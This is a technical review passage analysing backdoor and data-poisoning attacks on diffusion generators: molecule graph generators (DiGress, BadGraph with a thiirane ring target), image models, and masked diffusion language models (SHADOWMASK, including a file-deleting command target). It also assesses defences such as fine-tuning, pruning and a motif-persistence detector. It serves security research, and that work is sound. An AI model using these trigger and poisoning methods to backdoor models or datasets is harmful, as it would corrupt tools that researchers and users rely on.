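Invalid molecules are a weak target because standard chemistry software can detect them automatically, and anyone using a generator whose output is 15% invalid already has good reason to run that check. On MOSES, a user who generated 10,000 molecules would normally have about 8,300 left after the check, but only about 1,300 with the backdoor active. This would waste computing time and probably lead the user to investigate, but the check would still remove the invalid molecules.

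Wang and colleagues also consider chemically valid triggers, which could do more harm. A molecule with an unwanted but chemically possible group of atoms would pass the validity check and might reach later stages of drug screening. The attack would then have to be judged by whether the molecule contains the chosen group.

A control is especially important in that case because the trigger and the target are the same subgraph, so if the trigger is already in the starting noise, the model succeeds by keeping it. The control would measure how often a clean model keeps the same subgraph from the same noise. A clean DiGress model should usually lose it early in generation, but how often it does could depend on the subgraph and the number of denoising steps.

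### Whether the starting noise contains the trigger

The published description does not make clear how generation begins when the backdoor is active. The equations for the masked steps keep the trigger until the end of noising, but the next equation, the sampling algorithm and the proof about node order all omit it. Read literally, the algorithm starts from types drawn at random with the poisoned frequencies, with no planted trigger. However, the threat model allows the attacker to plant one by manipulating the starting noise.

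The formulas suggest that the starting graph must contain the trigger to activate the backdoor. If training used the mask throughout, every fully noised poisoned graph contained the trigger. The network would process a starting graph without it as a clean graph, whatever frequencies it was sampled from, and should denoise it into a normal molecule.

#### Telling the two limits apart

If training instead followed the equation without the mask, the trigger would fade as usual, and the network could recognise a poisoned start only by its type frequencies. With $r = 0.2$ and nine atoms, this would be difficult unless the blend added something very unusual.

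For example, if the clean bond frequencies are the earlier 72% none, 26% single, 1.9% double and 0.1% triple, and the blended-in frequencies $u$ consist entirely of single bonds, the poisoned limit has single bonds in 40.8% of node pairs. Among 36 pairs, clean noise has an average of 9.4 single bonds with a standard deviation of 2.6, while poisoned noise has an average of 14.7 with a standard deviation of 2.9. The two distributions overlap by about 34%, so the best possible guess about which one a graph came from would be wrong 17% of the time if both were equally common.

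Clean graphs outnumber poisoned ones by 19 to 1 in training, so an ideal model should treat an ambiguous starting graph as clean. Averaged over starting graphs from the poisoned limit, it would generate a poisoned molecule only about 34% of the time, which matches the overlap by coincidence. The table compares this with a starting graph that contains two adjacent triple bonds as the trigger. The first three rows are estimates for an ideal model at a 5% poisoning rate, ignoring node types.

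| Training | Starting noise | 9 atoms | 20 atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fades | Poisoned frequencies, no trigger | 34% | 92% |
| Trigger kept by the mask | Poisoned frequencies, no trigger | About 0% | About 0% |
| Trigger kept by the mask | Trigger planted | 99.5% | 94% |
| Reported by Wang and colleagues | | 100% (QM9) | 87% (MOSES), 85% (GuacaMol) |

The planted trigger best fits the reported success rates, which fall as molecules get larger. Frequencies are easier to recognise in a larger graph because it has more node pairs to count, so a model that relied on them should do better on drug-like molecules than on QM9. A planted trigger should work slightly less well in larger graphs, where the same subgraph appears by chance more often.

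This is only an inference. Larger molecules are also harder to generate, which could lower the success rate by itself. The estimate also depends heavily on which bonds the blend makes more common. If the blend consisted of triple bonds, a nine-atom starting graph would contain about seven of them, whereas clean noise would almost never contain more than one. The network could then tell that graph from clean noise without any planted trigger.

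Setting $r$ to 0, which makes the two sets of frequencies identical, would test whether the planted trigger or the frequencies are responsible for the attack's success. The attack should still work if the trigger is responsible, but its success rate should fall to about the poisoning rate if the frequencies are. The trigger's design should matter too. Three triple bonds in a triangle would appear by chance in only about one in a million 20-atom starting graphs, so adding an edge could make a planted trigger considerably more distinctive.

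The poisoning rate should matter more for large molecules than for small ones. Lowering the rate to 1% of the data would reduce the estimate for a planted trigger from 99.5% to 98% for molecules with nine atoms, and from 94% to 75% for those with 20. At the lower rate, chance triggers in clean graphs make up a larger share of the triggers the network receives at full noise.

Wang and colleagues also attack 200-node graphs from a stochastic block model, which divides nodes into communities and connects nodes in the same community more often. These graphs extend the attack beyond chemistry, but they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right, because even a small change in the limit distribution would be easy to recognise in graphs this large. Two hundred nodes form 19,900 pairs, so a given difference in edge frequency is about 24 times as large, measured in standard deviations, as it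 would be with nine nodes.

### Why node order still doesn't matter

Wang and colleagues prove that the backdoored generator still treats all orderings of a graph's nodes alike. The network remains permutation equivariant because the attack doesn't change its architecture. The loss is a sum over nodes and node pairs, so their order doesn't affect it. The mask also preserves the symmetry, as long as its rows and columns move with the nodes. If the trigger covers atoms 2, 5 and 7 and they are renumbered as 1, 3 and 4, the mask then covers 1, 3 and 4.

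The finished generator should also produce every ordering of a given graph with equal probability. Let $z$ be the starting graph and $\pi$ any reordering of its nodes. The probability of generating the reordered graph $\pi G$ is

$$p(\pi G) = \sum_z p(\pi G \mid \pi z)\,p(\pi z) = \sum_z p(G \mid z)\,p(z) = p(G)$$

The middle step uses two facts. The network's outputs for $z$ and $\pi z$ differ only in node order, and $z$ and $\pi z$ are equally likely as starting graphs. The second holds when the attacker draws every node type independently from one distribution and every edge type from another.

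Planting a trigger can break this symmetry. If the trigger always occupies the first three rows, starting graphs with the trigger in those rows are more likely than reordered copies, and the same is true of the generated graphs. The published proof leaves out the trigger, so it doesn't cover this case. The attacker can restore the symmetry by choosing the trigger's position at random each time. A user who ignores row numbers would see no difference, since the molecule is the same either way.

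### The same idea in image models

Chou and colleagues' attack on image diffusion also gives poisoned examples a different end point, but it does so gradually. An ordinary image model mixes each training picture with more and more Gaussian noise. For a poisoned example, the noised picture after $t$ steps is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \left(1-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\right)p + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

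where $x_0$ is the attacker's target picture, $p$ is an ordinary picture stamped with the trigger, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The target fades out as $\bar\alpha_t$ falls, and the stamped picture fades in. At the end, the average of the noise is $p$ instead of zero. The network learns to reverse this path and turn noise that contains the trigger into the target.

In image diffusion models, adding the trigger once, to the starting noise, is enough to activate the backdoor, partly because images contain so many values. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072. If a trigger shifts 500 of them by half a standard deviation each, the shifted noise is 11 standard deviations away from ordinary noise, and the two distributions overlap by about two parts in a hundred million. The starting graph for a nine-atom molecule has only 45 values, one type for each of the nine nodes and 36 node pairs.

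Chou and colleagues fine-tuned a public model trained on CIFAR-10 photographs for 50 epochs and found that poisoning 5% of the data was enough for the backdoor to work with most combinations of trigger and target. For a model of celebrity faces, 20% was enough to make the model generate a picture of a cat when the noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. The network could not have produced the cat by copying the trigger. In another test, the target was the trigger pattern in the same position, which is closer to the attack on graphs.

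Chou and colleagues found that clipping pixel values to their normal range throughout generation largely disabled their backdoor, while the quality of ordinary pictures stayed about the same. Node and edge types have no numerical range to clip, so this defense has no direct equivalent for DiGress.

TrojDiff, another attack on image diffusion models, also puts its trigger in the starting noise. It can produce more varied targets than a single fixed image.

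### Changing the final noise in language models

Masked diffusion language models are closer to DiGress because they also work with discrete types. They replace more and more tokens in a training text with a special mask token until all are masked, and learn to restore them. Generation starts from a sequence of masks. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) attacks these models by changing the end point of the noising for poisoned texts, so that each token ends as the trigger with probability $\rho$ and as a mask with probability $1-\rho$.

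Their noising matrix has the same form as Wang and colleagues', with masks and triggers in place of the blended type frequencies, but the ordinary and poisoned limits are much easier to tell apart. A language model's ordinary starting noise contains only masks, so a single trigger token identifies a poisoned start. DiGress's ordinary noise contains every type of node and edge, so its triggers can also appear by chance.

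Cao and colleagues also derive a continuous-time version, in which a token can change at any moment rather than at fixed steps. Tokens change at a rate $\lambda_t$, and each change draws a new state from the attacker's chosen end point. This helps explain how Wang and colleagues' attack can transfer to DisCo, a graph diffusion model that runs in continuous time. The attacker can change the distribution that new types are drawn from and set the rate to zero inside the trigger, where a zero rate has the same effect as the mask.

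#### How the trigger enters the text

In the tests without a user's question, Cao and colleagues start from a fully masked sequence. They place the trigger word at a random position in the first half and keep it there throughout generation. The attack succeeds if the second half begins with exactly the attacker's chosen text, such as a command that deletes a user's files. With one model, the success rate stayed at 100% whether generation took 32 steps or 1,024.

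Keeping the trigger in place is a fair test here because the target is a different piece of text. It would be unfair for the attack on graphs, where the trigger is also the target, because even a clean generator's output would contain the subgraph if the attacker put it back after every denoising step.

The starting noise in these tests also differs from the limit used in training. Cao and colleagues set $\rho$ to 1, so noising eventually turns every token of a poisoned text into the trigger, but the test sequences contain one trigger, one separator and 510 masks. The attack still works, which suggests that a network can respond to a trigger even when the noise around it doesn't match the training limit. A graph generator might respond similarly to a planted subgraph surrounded by ordinary noise.

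#### When ordinary poisoning also works

Cao and colleagues compare their attack, SHADOWMASK, with ordinary data poisoning, in which they put the trigger in the first half of some training texts and the target at the start of the second half. The table averages the published success rates over two text collections and two trigger-target pairs.

| Poisoning rate | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
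| SHADOWMASK, trained from scratch | 94% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Ordinary poisoning, trained from scratch | 2% | 77% | 81% | 93% |
| SHADOWMASK, fine-tuned | 69% | 93% | 95% | 95% |
| Ordinary poisoning, fine-tuned | 0.2% | 15% | 42% | 66% |

The altered noise helps most when the attacker can poison very little data or can only fine-tune part of an existing model. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, ordinary poisoning often worked when they trained a model from scratch with at least 0.5% of the data poisoned, although they call it ineffective.

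This seems to conflict with the failure of simple planting in graph generators, but the language models receive something resembling an input. Cao and colleagues describe these experiments as unconditional generation, yet the first half of the sequence acts as a prompt in which the trigger stays visible. Every poisoned text pairs that trigger with the target, so the network can learn the connection through ordinary noising. A molecule in DiGress's training data has no separate part that a user will supply later.

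SHADOWMASK also works when the model is given an explicit question. After Cao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, putting the trigger in a question produced the target every time. The share of ordinary answers that another language model judged acceptable fell from 85% to 82%. The later *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) planted eight SHADOWMASK backdoors in each of four models, and every one succeeded at least 87% of the time. *BadDLM* (Zhai, Ji and colleagues, posted in May 2026) presents a separate attack on such models that also covers several kinds of target.

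If the model takes a prompt, the attacker also doesn't need to control the starting noise. With an unconditional graph generator, an attacker without that control would have to persuade the user to run sampling code that plants the subgraph. A user who asks the model to complete a molecule fragment might supply the trigger on their own, but the output would contain that fragment anyway. The backdoor would matter there only if the attacker chose a target different from the trigger, as attacks on images and text usually do.

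## Backdooring a text-guided graph generator through its captions

A text-guided generator receives a written description as well as random noise, so an attacker can put the trigger in the text. Ye and colleagues' attack, BadGraph, does this by altering only the training data. The trigger is a word in the caption, and the subgraph is now the target, a small ring of atoms that the attacker wants in the generated molecule. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered captions that produce a molecule with the ring. (*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) uses the name BadGraph for an unrelated method, in which a language model alters graphs and their text to mislead other models.)

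### From a caption to a molecule

BadGraph attacks a latent diffusion model that Zhu, Xiao and Honavar introduced in *3M-Diffusion* (2024). Training has three stages:

1. A GNN encodes each molecule as a vector $z$, and a language model pretrained on scientific papers encodes its caption as a vector $c$. Training on about 300,000 molecule–caption pairs aligns the two encoders, so that matching molecules and captions get similar vectors.
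2. A decoder learns to turn $z$ back into the molecule.
3. A diffusion model learns to produce $z$ from random noise, given $c$.

For molecule $i$ in a batch, the alignment loss is

$$-\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(z_i,c_i)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(\cos(z_i,c_j)/\tau\right)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how strongly the loss reacts to small differences in similarity. This is the cross-entropy loss for picking the molecule's own caption out of all the captions in the batch.

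The third stage adds noise to the molecule's vector but not to the caption's. The loss is

$$\lambda_t\,\big\lVert \hat z_\theta\big(\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,\;t,\;c\big)-z\big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\lambda_t$ is a weight and $\hat z_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the original vector. As $\alpha_t$ falls towards zero, the molecule disappears from the network's input, but $c$ stays intact at every step. Noising therefore can't erase a trigger in the caption, as it erases a subgraph planted in DiGress's training graphs.

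During generation, the text encoder, which stays fixed after the first stage, turns the user's caption into $c$. The diffusion model turns noise into $z$, and the decoder assembles the molecule one substructure at a time. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, every generated molecule was chemically valid.

### Poisoning the captions and molecules

Ye and colleagues' main target is thiirane (ethylene sulfide), a real but rare ring of two carbon atoms and one sulfur atom. The ring is strained and reactive, and they describe it as potentially toxic. The main trigger is the word THIIRANE in square brackets at the start of the caption.

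To poison a pair, the attacker looks for an atom that might accept another bond: a carbon with fewer than four neighbours, a nitrogen with fewer than three or an oxygen with fewer than two. They attach the ring there and check that the new molecule obeys the rules of valence and aromaticity. It must also stay below 3M-Diffusion's limit of 30 atoms, so the original can have at most 26 non-hydrogen atoms. If a check fails, the attacker tries the next atom, and drops the pair if no atom works. When an atom passes, the attacker adds the trigger to the caption. The victim then trains the decoder and the diffusion model as usual.

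Doan's attack on molecule classifiers also attaches chemically possible groups, but it chooses the group that makes poisoned molecules most similar to clean ones in the target class. BadGraph doesn't need this similarity because no label has to look plausible. But the caption becomes less accurate, since it still describes the molecule without the ring.

It is unclear whether the poisoned pairs replace the originals. The text describes an attacker who modifies part of the dataset, but the published algorithm adds the poisoned pairs to the whole original dataset. If the originals are kept, every poisoned pair has a clean counterpart that differs only in lacking the trigger and the ring, which should make the link between trigger and ring especially easy to learn.

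### Success rates

The table gives the ASR on four datasets of molecules and captions, averaged over three runs.

| Poisoning rate | ChEBI-20 | PubChem | PCDes | MoMu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 33.4% | 36.0% | 41.0% | 50.0% |
| 14% | 58.4% | 68.0% | 61.0% | 66.0% |
| 19% | 69.9% | 69.0% | 69.0% | 74.0% |
| 24% | 75.8% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% |
| 29% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| 34% | 80.1% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 86.0% |

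The abstract's claim that poisoning less than 10% of the data can achieve a 50% success rate holds only for MoMu. On the other three datasets, the rate at 9% poisoning was between 33% and 41%. The abstract's claim that 24% poisoning is enough for a success rate above 80% is also strictly true only for MoMu, though PubChem and PCDes reached 80.0%.

According to the revised version of the paper, MoMu has its own test captions but shares its training set with PCDes, so the four datasets include only three training sets. The clean model follows MoMu's captions badly, and only 26% of its molecules resemble the ones described, compared with 81% on PCDes. The trigger still works slightly better on MoMu at most poisoning rates, possibly because a caption that the model can't use well interferes less with the trigger.

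These poisoning rates are much higher than the 5% that Zhang and colleagues used against classifiers. In principle, lower rates should work too, because every training caption with the trigger comes with a ring. A generator that had learned the data perfectly would produce the ring for every triggered caption, whatever the poisoning rate, so the failures must come from imperfect learning.

Small datasets are one possible reason, but the share of poisoned examples seems to matter more here than their number. At a 9% poisoning rate, PubChem's 6,912 training pairs include only about 620 poisoned examples. ChEBI-20, with 15,409 training pairs, has more than twice as many at the same rate, but its ASR was slightly lower.

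The ASR also levels off at 80% to 86%, possibly because the decoder sometimes loses the ring when it turns a vector back into a molecule. If so, poisoning more captions won't help much. Encoding and decoding molecules that contain the ring, then counting how many still have it, would test this.

### The trigger and the ring on their own

In the revised version, Ye and colleagues also poisoned the captions and the molecules separately on PubChem, at a poisoning rate of 34%.

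| Training data | ASR | Similarity | Novelty | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Not listed | 86.3% | 61.2% | 32.7% |
| Trigger in captions only | 0% | 84.2% | 60.5% | 32.6% |
| Ring in molecules only | 36.4% | 78.3% | 74.3% | 56.0% |
| Both | 82.0% | 87.5% | 64.9% | 34.9% |

The last three columns describe molecules generated from captions without the trigger. Similarity is the share of molecules whose chemical fingerprint, a list of structural features, has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with that of the molecule described in the caption. Among the molecules above 0.5, novelty is the share that are below 0.8, and diversity is the average distance between molecules.

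The trigger is the name of the target, thiirane, so a generator might produce that structure simply because the caption mentions it. The 0% result rules out this explanation, although training on triggered captions paired with ordinary molecules may also have reduced the word's effect on the model's output.

When only the molecules carried the ring, 36.4% of outputs contained it, close to the 34% of the training data that did. An unconditional generator that learns the poisoned share of its data should give the same result. Although this generator has captions, they don't indicate which molecules have the ring, so they can't help the model predict it.

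This control also suggests that Ye and colleagues counted molecules one by one when they computed the ASR. Zhu and colleagues generated five molecules per caption. If Ye and colleagues had done the same and counted a success whenever any of the five had the ring, a 34% share would have given an ASR of about 87%, not 36.4%.

### Why the noise process can stay as it is

Adding the trigger to the captions changes what the generator can learn from the same molecules. Write $T$ for a caption, $t$ for the trigger and $g$ for the ring. The poisoned training data teaches the two conditional distributions

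$$p(G\mid T) \approx p_{\text{clean}}(G\mid T), \qquad p(G\mid T\oplus t) \approx p_{\text{poisoned}}(G\oplus g\mid T)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the trigger to the caption or the ring to the molecule. Unlike an unconditional generator, a text-guided one can use the caption to keep clean and poisoned molecules apart.

The caption corresponds to the input graph in a classifier, and the molecule to the label. The loss falls when the diffusion model associates the trigger with vectors that decode to molecules with a ring, and the clean pairs raise the loss if the model adds the ring to every molecule.

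Because the user supplies the trigger through the normal input, the attacker doesn't need any control over the starting noise, or the masked noise that Wang and colleagues used to keep a subgraph visible during DiGress's training.

### Weak triggers and ordinary captions

Because the text encoder stays fixed in the poisoned stages, the trigger can act only by changing the caption's vector. A trigger that barely changes the vector should be hard for the diffusion model to detect. Ye and colleagues varied the trigger's length and position on PubChem at a poisoning rate of 34%, and their results broadly fit this. The last column of the table is an estimate, not one of their measurements.

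| Trigger | Position | ASR | Change in novelty, ordinary captions (points) | Ordinary outputs with a ring, if the overall share is 34% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single raised dot | Start | 54.8% | +9.8 | 23% |
| 3 letters in brackets | Start | 55.9% | +8.9 | 23% |
| 4 letters in brackets | Start | 63.1% | +7.6 | 19% |
| 5 letters in brackets | Start | 81.4% | +4.1 | 10% |
| 8 letters in brackets | Start | 82.0% | +3.7 | 9% |
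| 8 letters in brackets | After a random sentence | 71.1% | +7.8 | 15% |
| 8 letters in brackets | End | 66.2% | +8.3 | 17% |
| A whole sentence | Start | 83.2% | +1.5 | 9% |

Length alone doesn't explain these results. One letter worked better than three, and almost all of the improvement came between four letters and five. The language model breaks unfamiliar words into pieces, so the jump may depend on how it splits each string. The triggers with five or more letters are also all beginnings of THIIRANE, unlike those with two to four letters (TS, TRI and THIR). Unrelated words of the same lengths would be a useful comparison.

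The least effective triggers also changed ordinary output the most. One explanation is that the model does not reliably distinguish captions with a weak trigger from captions without one, so it puts some rings in the wrong molecules. The last column shows the share of ordinary outputs that would contain the ring if the generator still put it in 34% of molecules overall, given a mix of captions like the training data. With the dot as the trigger, the ring would be missing from 45% of triggered outputs and would appear in about 23% of ordinary ones.

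The changes in novelty fit these estimates quite well. Poisoning only the molecules put the ring in 36.4% of outputs and raised novelty by 13.1 points. If the two scale proportionally, a rise of 9.8 points would correspond to about 27% of outputs. The change in diversity suggests a much smaller leak, since diversity rose by 23.3 points in that control but only 3.1 with the dot. The estimate would also be too high if the decoder loses rings, rather than the model putting them in the wrong molecules.

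Ye and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is stealthy because most quality measures change by less than five points. None of these measures is a count of rings in the molecules generated from ordinary captions, which would show whether it is. The fingerprint distributions of the clean and backdoored models also differ only slightly, with KL divergences of 0.021 and 0.013, but a comparison over all fingerprint features could easily miss one extra ring in every ten or twenty molecules.

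Validity stayed at 100% throughout, as it would with or without a backdoor, because the decoder produces only valid molecules. On MoMu, similarity rose from 26.4% to 36.1% as the poisoning rate increased. Ye and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that the added rings make the training molecules more varied and closer to the MoMu test set.

#### A more common ring

Ye and colleagues also tried thiophene, a common, stable ring of four carbon atoms and one sulfur atom, with its name in brackets as the trigger. At a poisoning rate of 31.3%, the ASR was 88.6%, higher than for thiirane at 34%. Similarity, novelty and diversity on ordinary captions stayed within 3.5 points of the clean model.

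The attack evidently isn't limited to one unusual ring, but the higher success rate is hard to interpret. A clean generator will sometimes produce a common ring anyway, and may do so more often when the caption names the ring. The paper doesn't report how often a clean generator produces thiophene from the same triggered captions.

### Which training stage creates the backdoor

Ye and colleagues poisoned different stages of training to find out where the backdoor forms. Poisoning only the alignment data gave an attack success rate of 0%. Poisoning the data for the decoder and the diffusion model gave 82.0%, as did poisoning all three stages. They conclude that the backdoor forms in the second and third stages, where the diffusion model connects the trigger to certain vectors and the decoder learns to turn those vectors into molecules with the ring.

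The decoder is another reason to expect 0% in the first case. It trained only on clean molecules, which rarely if ever contain thiirane, and it builds molecules from a fixed set of substructures. This kind of decoder usually takes that set from its training molecules, and if this one did, the set may not have included the ring. The attack would then have failed even if poisoned alignment had given the trigger a very distinctive vector. A fairer test would use a common ring such as thiophene, which the clean decoder can already produce.

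Zhu and colleagues' results give some independent support for the conclusion. Leaving out alignment lowered similarity on PubChem only from 87.1% to 86.2%, although they call the drop substantial. The diffusion model can evidently learn what captions mean without much help from alignment, and it could probably learn the trigger the same way. Training the decoder and the diffusion model together lowered similarity more, and doing so without alignment reduced it to 10.2%.

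The experiment also doesn't separate the effects of poisoning the second and third stages. An attacker needs both a decoder that can generate the ring and a diffusion model that steers the decoder toward it when the caption contains the trigger. For a common ring, poisoning the diffusion stage alone might be enough.

The dataset in this experiment is also uncertain. According to the text, the later stages used ChEBI-20, but the published figures for the clean model and the standard attack are identical to those for PubChem. This doesn't affect the contrast between 0% and 82%, but it leaves unclear how well the result holds on a second dataset.

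### How practical the attack is

At a poisoning rate of 34%, anyone who opened the released dataset would probably notice that about a third of the captions start with the same bracketed word. Ye and colleagues' sentence trigger, which says that the molecule has "unique cyclic sulfur-containing motifs", reads more naturally, but it is still conspicuous when some 2,000 captions open with it word for word.

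In Ye and colleagues' scenario, the attacker publishes a dataset with poisoned captions, and users train the model themselves. An attacker who instead trained the model and released only that would keep the captions hidden. They could also change the loss or the weights, so they wouldn't have to rely on poisoned data.

Someone also has to put the trigger in the caption. A chemist who types "thiirane" probably wants thiirane, and the sentence trigger is more or less a request for a ring that contains sulfur. In both cases, the generator would give users roughly what they requested. The raised dot is a better test of a harmful backdoor because it has no chemical meaning, and a user could paste it in with copied text without noticing. It worked 54.8% of the time, still far more than the 36.4% from planting the ring alone.

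A molecule with a thiirane ring passes a validity check, unlike the invalid molecules in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, and could end up in another model's training data. Drug developers often filter out such reactive groups, so a less notorious target might pass more of their filters. Ye and colleagues' examples include triggered molecules that otherwise look much like the ones requested, but the paper gives no similarity figures for triggered output as a whole.

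### Attacks on other conditional generators

All the evidence on BadGraph comes from 3M-Diffusion. Ye and colleagues expect the attack to work on similar models because it doesn't depend on the details of the architecture, though they say each model may need its own trigger design. *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) argues more generally that attacks through the conditioning input could carry over between diffusion and flow models, because both use that input to guide generation. BadGraph still seems to be the only published backdoor attack on a conditional graph generator. Other recent security work on graph diffusion, such as *Inference Attacks Against Graph Generative Diffusion Models* (2026), concerns privacy attacks, which aim to recover information about the training graphs.

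The closest later work is on protein models, which represent proteins as sequences of amino acids instead of graphs. In *Poisoning the corpora of protein design systems during pre-training and retrieval*, Koilakos, Provatas and colleagues (2026) trained two autoregressive models on data in which a short trigger sequence always came before a sequence chosen by the attacker. They count the attack as successful when the model's continuation reproduces at least 90% of the chosen sequence, or as much of it as fits in the output.

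With 1% of the data poisoned throughout training, both models learned the backdoor after seeing roughly 5,000 to 12,500 poisoned examples. When poisoned examples made up 0.1% of the total and came mostly late in training, one of the models produced the chosen sequence about half the time after seeing 200 of them. Output without the trigger stayed almost the same as a clean model's. This makes a similar attack on autoregressive graph generators more plausible.

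These rates are far below BadGraph's, but the numbers of poisoned examples are similar. BadGraph's experiments used between about 600 and several thousand poisoned pairs, in much smaller datasets. The protein models also have an easier connection to learn, because the same attacker's sequence directly follows the trigger every time. In BadGraph, the trigger passes through a fixed text encoder, and the ring is attached to a different molecule in each example.

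Koilakos and colleagues also redirected a text-guided protein generator without poisoning its training. This generator searches a collection of existing proteins for descriptions that match the user's request and builds new sequences partly from fragments of the matching proteins. The attacker adds a record to the collection with a description written to match the request. For requests in ordinary prose, the generator retrieved the attacker's record 97% of the time, and in 21% of those cases the new protein acquired the attacker's chosen segment. The same attack should be possible on a graph generator that retrieves example molecules, and the attacker would need neither a trigger nor access to the training data.

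## Detecting and removing backdoors in graph generators

Someone who uses a graph generator through an online service sees only the finished graphs. A user who downloads the model also has its weights and can record the steps of generation, and a user who trains the model has the training data too. Almost all the evidence on defences comes from the two papers that introduced the attacks.

### Checking the finished graphs

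A validity check removes the invalid molecules that Wang and colleagues use as their target. They warn that it is unlikely to be a complete solution because chemically valid triggers also work, but their experiment doesn't really support this. They used three uncommon fragments from QM9 molecules as triggers (a fluorine atom, a pair of bonded nitrogens and the group O=C–F), with success rates of 78%, 100% and 100%. The target was still an invalid molecule, so a validity check would have removed every success. The molecules probably became invalid because the trigger always replaced the last atoms in the list, whatever bonds they had. For example, replacing an atom that has two bonds with fluorine gives an invalid molecule, because fluorine can form only one.

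The warning does apply to BadGraph, whose molecules are always valid, so a filter would catch only the reactive groups on its list.

Wang and colleagues also argue that backdoored graphs are hard to recognise by their structure. They consider a defence that compares a new graph with clean graphs of the same size and flags it if the similarity is below a threshold. They measured the average distance between 100 clean graphs and the same graphs with the trigger planted, but they report no results from such a detector.

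| Distance | QM9 | MOSES | GuacaMol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph edit distance | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Normalized Laplacian distance | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The edit distance is based on the number of edits needed to turn one graph into the other, and the Laplacian distance compares matrices that describe the graphs' connections. The edit distances must be scaled somehow, since planting a trigger normally takes at least one whole edit.

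We can't tell whether these distances are small without knowing how far apart clean graphs usually are. If the typical Laplacian distance between two clean QM9 molecules were 0.4, the trigger would be well hidden, but at 0.1 it would stand out. A defender also wouldn't have the original version of a suspicious graph to compare it with. Without a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, the distances don't establish that the attack evades detection. The main experiments also use triggers such as three oxygens joined by triple bonds, which a search for impossible bonds would find however similar the rest of the graph was to the original.

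### Changing the model's weights

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their backdoored DiGress models in two ways. The first continues training on the clean training graphs. The second adds poisoned graphs but noises them in the ordinary way, so they approach the clean limit distribution. The table gives attack success rates for $r = 0.2$, where the poisoned limit is closest to the clean one.

| | No defence | Clean graphs, 100 epochs | With 10% poisoned graphs, 100 epochs |
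|---|---|---|---|
| QM9 | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| MOSES | 90% | 82% | 77% |
| GuacaMol | 92% | 90% | 81% |

If the success rate counts every invalid molecule, it would still be about 17% on MOSES after the backdoor was completely removed. Clean fine-tuning therefore removed only about a ninth of the backdoor's effect. The likely reason is that ordinary noise rarely contains the trigger, so the network gets very few examples of turning a noisy graph that contains the trigger into a normal molecule. A shortage of clean data can't be the reason, because the defender had the clean training graphs.

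The second kind of fine-tuning should work better in principle, since the defender already has some poisoned graphs. Wang and colleagues base it on adversarial training, in which a classifier trains on altered inputs with their correct labels. But as they describe it, their version resembles simply planting the backdoor, because ordinary noising erases the trigger from the network's input while the poisoned graph remains the training target. A closer equivalent of adversarial training would keep the trigger in the noisy graph and use the original molecule as the target. The weak results may therefore be due more to the design of this defence than to the strength of the backdoor.

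Fine-tuning also did little to weaken the version of the attack on DisCo, the continuous-time model. The attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time after either kind of fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues report that fine-tuning on either clean data or a "trigger-only" dataset changed BadGraph's success rate by less than one point. The trigger-only result is surprising. If that dataset paired triggered captions with unaltered molecules, as in their earlier control, fine-tuning on it should have directly trained the model to ignore the trigger. Training on such pairs from the start gave a success rate of 0%. The fine-tuning may have been too weak, but the paper doesn't report how long it lasted or how much data it used.

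#### Pruning

Fine-pruning removes the neurons that respond least to clean data, because a backdoor may depend on neurons that are otherwise idle. Wang and colleagues ranked the neurons of a backdoored QM9 model using five batches of clean molecules, pruned the least active ones and fine-tuned the model for five epochs. In the last column of the table, the share of molecules that are invalid without the trigger has been subtracted.

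| Neurons pruned | ASR | Invalid without the trigger | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3% | 97 |
| 10% | 95% | 3% | 92 |
| 20% | 67% | 3% | 64 |
| 30% | 54% | 14% | 40 |
| 40% | 47% | 45% | 2 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning fails to selectively eliminate the backdoor. This is right if they mean that no setting removed the backdoor and left a useful model. But pruning 20% of the neurons did have a selective effect, because it cut the backdoor's success rate by a third without affecting validity. They also cite the 47% success rate at the highest pruning setting as evidence that the backdoor survives. At that setting, the model generated almost as many invalid molecules without the trigger, so the trigger made hardly any difference.

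Longer fine-tuning after pruning might have restored some of the lost validity, since it lasted only five epochs, compared with 100 in the other experiments. Pruning may also damage the model in ways that validity doesn't measure, for example by changing the types of molecules it generates. Wang and colleagues report pruning results only for QM9, a dataset of very small molecules.

### Watching the generation steps

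The most successful defence against the attack on DiGress examines the graphs that the model produces on the way to the final one. It looks for motifs that are present for an unusually large part of the process, without knowing the trigger. Wang and colleagues record ten intermediate graphs from each run and list all the motifs of a chosen size in each. The persistence of motif $H$ in run $i$ is the share of those ten graphs that contain it:

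$$p_i(H) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbb{1}\big[H \text{ occurs in } G^{(i)}_{t_k}\big]$$

They then compare this with the motif's mean persistence $\mu_H$ and standard deviation $\sigma_H$ in clean runs. The run's anomaly score is that of its most unusual motif:

$$S_i = \max_H \frac{p_i(H)-\mu_H}{\sigma_H+\epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The detector flags a run if its score is above the 95th percentile of scores from the clean calibration runs, so it should falsely flag about 5% of clean runs.

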